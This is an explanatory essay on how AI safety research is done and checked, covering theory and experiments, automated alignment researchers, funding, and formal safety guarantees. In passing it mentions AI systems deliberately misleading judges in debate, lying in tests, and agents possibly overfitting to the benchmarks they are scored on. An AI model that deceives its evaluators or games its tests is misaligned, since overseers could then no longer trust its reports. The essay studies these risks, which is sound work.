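Anyone can check a forecast of AI progress against new data within a year or two. Researchers who want to keep AI systems safe once they are far more capable than people have no such data, and they disagree about what to study. Some work on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised goal-directed agents. They hope this research will apply to future AI systems. Others do empirical alignment research, running experiments on existing AI systems to learn whether these do what their developers intend and how to make them do so.

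A decade ago most AI safety research was theoretical. The best-known organization doing it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Then neural networks began to succeed at many tasks, and language models gave researchers something to experiment on. Yudkowsky later said that too little time was left for agent foundations to have much effect. By 2025 experiments dominated the field, and theorists now often complain that their colleagues undervalue them. In economics, that complaint usually comes from people who work without formal models.

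### Mathematics before the machines exist

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand agents, which are real, whereas mathematicians can study any axioms they like. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, rather than testing theories against observations as scientists do. He says he has never felt that he needed an experiment next.

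His main reason is that the powerful agents he worries about don't exist. He expects them to be deadly by default, so building one to study it wouldn't be worth the risk. Existing AI models can be tested, but in his view they don't yet show the behaviour he wants to understand. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He compares this to the theory of computation. Once people had the idea of a computing machine, they could work out a lot about what such machines can do without building one, and they developed much of the theory of quantum computers the same way. He doesn't object to other people's experiments, which he considers useful for other questions.

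Defenders of theory also make practical arguments. Nobody knows how much time is left, and slow research is worth more if there are decades. Methods that work on systems about as capable as people may fail on much more capable ones. A good mathematician isn't necessarily a good experimenter, so the field might gain little by moving people between theory and experiment. Theory is also cheap because it needs few computers. These are good reasons to fund some theory, but they don't show which theory to fund.

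### A theory with nothing to test yet

An anonymous commenter on Altair's essay found it hard to believe that experiments could be irrelevant. The commenter argued that researchers can't test a superintelligent system, but they can observe humans and run cheap experiments on language models, which are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic. If a theory of agency explains nothing about humans or language models, the commenter asked, why should anyone trust it about the first really powerful AI? Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because it concerns extreme energies.

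Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, but he doesn't have one yet. He had been working on it for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This is a fair answer to the charge that he doesn't care about evidence, but it means that for several years funders can't tell whether such a theory will work.

Both sides appealed to the history of science. Altair wrote that Alan Turing developed the theory of computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters corrected this, saying that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical machines came later. His work therefore shows that theory can turn out to be extremely useful even when nobody planned it, but he is a poor example of somebody who set out to solve a practical problem by theory alone and succeeded. Another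 commenter listed Einstein's thought experiments and information theory among the successes of reasoning from first principles. The anonymous critic replied that scientists had then tested such ideas rigorously, and that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest.

Much depends on whether agency resembles computation, which has a simple and general theory. Mateusz Bagiński, who liked the essay, suggested that agency might instead resemble the complex systems in biology. Researchers can prove some neat results about such systems, but they have to observe or simulate much of their behaviour.

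Another objection is that the theorists settled on their assumptions before language models existed. Some of their work assumes an agent with unlimited computing power, or with a sharp boundary between its own reasoning and the outside world, and language models have neither. The anonymous critic pointed out that Nate Soares of MIRI expected the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If Soares is right, a theory of agents that have such a goal may not describe the first systems that matter.

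Theory has had at least one modest success with language models. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction, impossible to run in practice, that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well at the kind of prediction task this method defines, without extra training on it, and reports that an experiment supported this. He calls the evidence "very loose", but it is the kind of link between an idealised model and a real system that the critics had asked for.

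### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth thinks the field has made the opposite mistake. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk man in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth says these researchers work on easy problems rather than the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

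He explains this mainly by selection. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field together. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even if the sensors that people rely on have been tampered with. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, without anyone having to decide that his problem matters more.

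The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year half of the first group and 90% of the second see enough progress to stay. After three years, about 6 people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones, so about 85% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. The calculation doesn't account for importance, so the result would be the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. Wentworth admits this. He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and links to other essays for the argument.

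Wentworth also thinks that individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. In his account, a newcomer glimpses the real difficulty, sees no way to start, and turns to something easier. She then finds a justification, for example that her work will make near-term AI safe enough to help with the rest. This may be true of some people. But he also says that anyone who avoids the hard problem will always find another justification, so a researcher who defends her choice with good reasons looks the same as one who is fooling herself. The claim therefore needs evidence other than what researchers say in their own defence.

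Some researchers reply that moving to experiments was a sensible response to the success of neural networks, and that the mistake was waiting so long. Others work on problems Wentworth dismisses, such as debate, and think they are important. It is also rational to prefer a problem one can solve. If solving an easy problem would reduce the danger by 1 unit and has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 0.5 units on average. A hard problem worth 20 units with a 2% chance of success is worth 0.4. If the chance were 4%, the hard problem would be worth 0.8 and be the better choice, but nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

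The anonymous critic of Altair's essay replied that theorists are subject to the streetlight effect too, in that they study simplified models because they can prove things about them. Turner's theorems about power-seeking are a good example. He made steady progress for years before deciding that he had misunderstood what reward does in training. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, because physicists tend to see ways to approach the hard problems immediately. Turner's experience suggests that this isn't enough, because a researcher can also make progress on a tractable model of the wrong thing.

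### How each kind of work can be checked

In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, Carlsmith divides the field more usefully, by how people can check whether a piece of research is right.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score has improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
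| Normal science: experiments | They test predictions and run further experiments | Finding that training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave more widely |
| Normal science: mathematics | They check the proof | A theorem about idealised agents |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Listing the ways in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe |

Carlsmith groups mathematics with biology and physics because people have strong, well-established ways of checking it. He defines conceptual research as work on questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle in time. His standard examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, although it took great conceptual skill, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

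Carlsmith thinks conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate because people have a poor record at it. Physicists usually come to agree eventually, whereas philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, but Carlsmith doesn't find this very reassuring.

In agent foundations, any competent mathematician can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but whether those assumptions describe a system that somebody will build is a conceptual question. The dispute about the power-seeking theorems was almost entirely about that question, since hardly anyone doubted the proofs. A field that gives credit for what referees can check may therefore reward the theorem and overlook the weaker argument that it applies to real systems. Similarly, an experimenter can measure exactly how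 often a model lies in a test, but needs a conceptual argument to say what this implies about a much more capable successor.

Carlsmith expects that people will need conceptual research to build a safe superintelligence, but perhaps not much more of it to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best humans. He also thinks experiments can improve how researchers check conceptual work. For instance, researchers can take questions whose answers they know, have one AI system argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks correctly. Nobody should rely on a method for harder questions if it fails on these, but a method that works on these may still fail on harder ones, particularly if an AI system is deliberately misleading its judges.

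### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could fix ten known failures in a language model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable.

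The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. An agent could have learned to do well only on the tests it was working with, so Chen and colleagues also checked the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods still worked. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results.

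Anthropic reports that research agents running its model Claude closed 85% of the gap between a model's original score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started at 60 out of 100, for example, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the humans to 68. Anthropic says the agents achieved this "through iterative testing", so some of the difference may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of the ideas. The company also has an obvious interest in showing that Claude is good at this work.

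The tasks all had a score, as did those in two earlier studies from Anthropic's research programme. In Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), *A3*, an agent reduced a model's measured rate of failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents did better than humans at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their findings and restrict their conclusion to "well-characterized failures", although the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out that restriction.

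Automation could therefore make Wentworth's selection effect much stronger. If an agent can do a year's work on measurable failures in a week, the amount of such work will increase greatly, while work on unmeasured dangers continues at the old speed. Automation favours whatever is easy to check, which can include mathematics as well as experiments, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Akerlof's hardness bias fits this better than a preference for formal models does, since he counts both proofs and precise measurements as hard.

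If AI agents handle measurable research, such as work on sycophancy, human researchers might also have more time for questions where progress can't be scored. Whether they would spend it that way presumably depends on what funders and employers reward.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that automated research could mislead people even when it looks good. Training selects for work that passes review, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and systems trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain error 20% of the time. All three will miss it 0.8% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model that always miss the same things.

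### Theorems for decoration

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt borrowed the word "mathiness" from Romer's criticism of economics to describe papers that use mathematics to impress readers rather than to explain. They complained of theorems that lend authority to an experimental result without supporting it. Their examples included one of Steinhardt's own papers and the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. The Adam paper included a proof that the method works on a simple class of problems to which neural networks don't belong. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but engineers kept using Adam because it worked.

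Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples and did not measure how common the fault was. It would be most tempting where authors can't predict what referees will reward, and there is good evidence that reviewing is unpredictable. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Running the process again would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. This shows that reviewing is unreliable, but the experiment did not test whether equations helped a paper, so it is not evidence of a bias towards mathematics.

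### Where the papers and the money go

Most published work in technical AI safety is now experimental. One catalogue of the field's 2025 output lists roughly 770 papers by research area, not counting a separate list for the big companies. About 65, or 8%, are in its theory section, and ten of these are on agent foundations in the narrow sense. The catalogue lists 44 papers on a single experimental technique, which breaks down a neural network's internal activity into understandable parts. Other sections also contain some theory, and the categories are loose, so theory's true share may be somewhat higher.

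These figures don't show whether theory gets too little attention. Theoretical work can be slow. After more than three years, Altair still had no theory that made strong claims, while an experimenter may finish several papers in a year. The catalogue also mostly captures problems on which someone can already write a paper, as its compilers acknowledge, so counting papers favours work that is easier to do and measure.

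Some public money, by contrast, has gone to theoretical work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity and game theory.

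The fund started in July 2025 with £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and chose 60, an average of about £450,000 each.

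The announcement doesn't divide the money between theory and experiment, and its examples suggest that doing so would be difficult. The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They start from mathematics but plan to test the method on models of a meaningful size. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems that can remember or deliberately forget.

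UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the same research agenda, asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, rather than idealisations like Solomonoff induction. It also lists many facts about training that engineers rely on but nobody can explain, such as why some learning rates work better than others. This sort of theory is easier to defend against critics of agent foundations because what it studies already exists and experiments can show that the theory is wrong.

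The programme may not last. AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### A guarantee of one in a million

The most ambitious hope for mathematics in AI safety is to prove that a system won't cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system's actions won't lead to those outcomes, or at least an upper limit on the probability that they will.

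A proof would be much stronger evidence than a series of tests, because tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, while a proof covers every situation in the formal model. But it does not cover situations outside that model.

Suppose that a proof limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million if the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model omits some route to catastrophe, and that such a route, if it exists, has a 1% chance of leading to one. The omitted route then adds a risk of

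$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$$

or 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the limit in the proof. The table shows how the overall risk changes with a better proof or a better model.

| Limit given by the proof | Chance that the model omits a route | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5% | 501 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5% | 500 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 51 in a million |
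| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 2 in a million |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger has almost no effect on the overall risk. To bring that risk near the advertised figure, the developers would have to be 99.99% sure that their model omits no such route. They can't prove this, because the proof assumes the model is correct, and they can't easily test it, because the routes that matter are the ones nobody has thought of. In Carlsmith's terms, the 5% comes from conceptual research, and the overall risk estimate depends on it far more than on the mathematics.

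The proof could still be very useful. If the unconstrained system had a 1% risk of catastrophe through the routes in the model, the total risk would be 1.05%, and the proof would cut that to about 0.05%, a reduction by a factor of more than 20. But it would be a mistake to tell a government that the risk is one in a million, because that treats the unmodelled part as zero, as the economist does when reporting +2 as the whole effect of a policy.

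Computer security has a real example of such an omission. Researchers have proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification says. Their proofs assume that the hardware behaves as described and leave out information that leaks through how long operations take. In 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors that lets one program read another's secret data through this kind of timing leak. The proofs didn't cover this attack, though they were still correct and seL4 is still far more reliable than most software.

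An operating system is also much easier to model than a society. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that the dangers people worry about most involve biology, human behaviour and other physical systems that nobody can describe completely or measure precisely enough. For instance, proving that a laboratory machine will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what harms the human body.

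Supporters of the approach know that the model may be wrong. They propose considering many possible world models at once, and monitoring the system as it runs so that it can switch to a simple, safe fallback when events stop matching the model. If monitoring caught 90% of the dangerous cases that the model missed, the risk in the example would fall from about 500 in a million to about 50, though the 90% figure would need its own evidence. Using many models helps only if at least one of them includes the missing route. Levins's method of comparing models in biology has the same limitation.

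Other mathematical guarantees in AI safety depend on assumptions about training. Some proofs about debate show that AI systems will answer honestly in all but a small fraction of cases. UK AISI points out that some of these guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium described in the proof. Even then, a failure rate of one in a thousand means 1,000 failures in a million answers, and in some uses a single failure could do great damage.

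Guaranteed safe AI remains a small research programme. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for work along these lines, but the 2025 catalogue lists only five papers on it and includes an estimate that 10 to 100 people work on it full time. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, has a grant from the Alignment Project for a related but less formal design. One part of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This design lacks the certainty of a proof, but a reader who knows something the designers left out might notice the omission.
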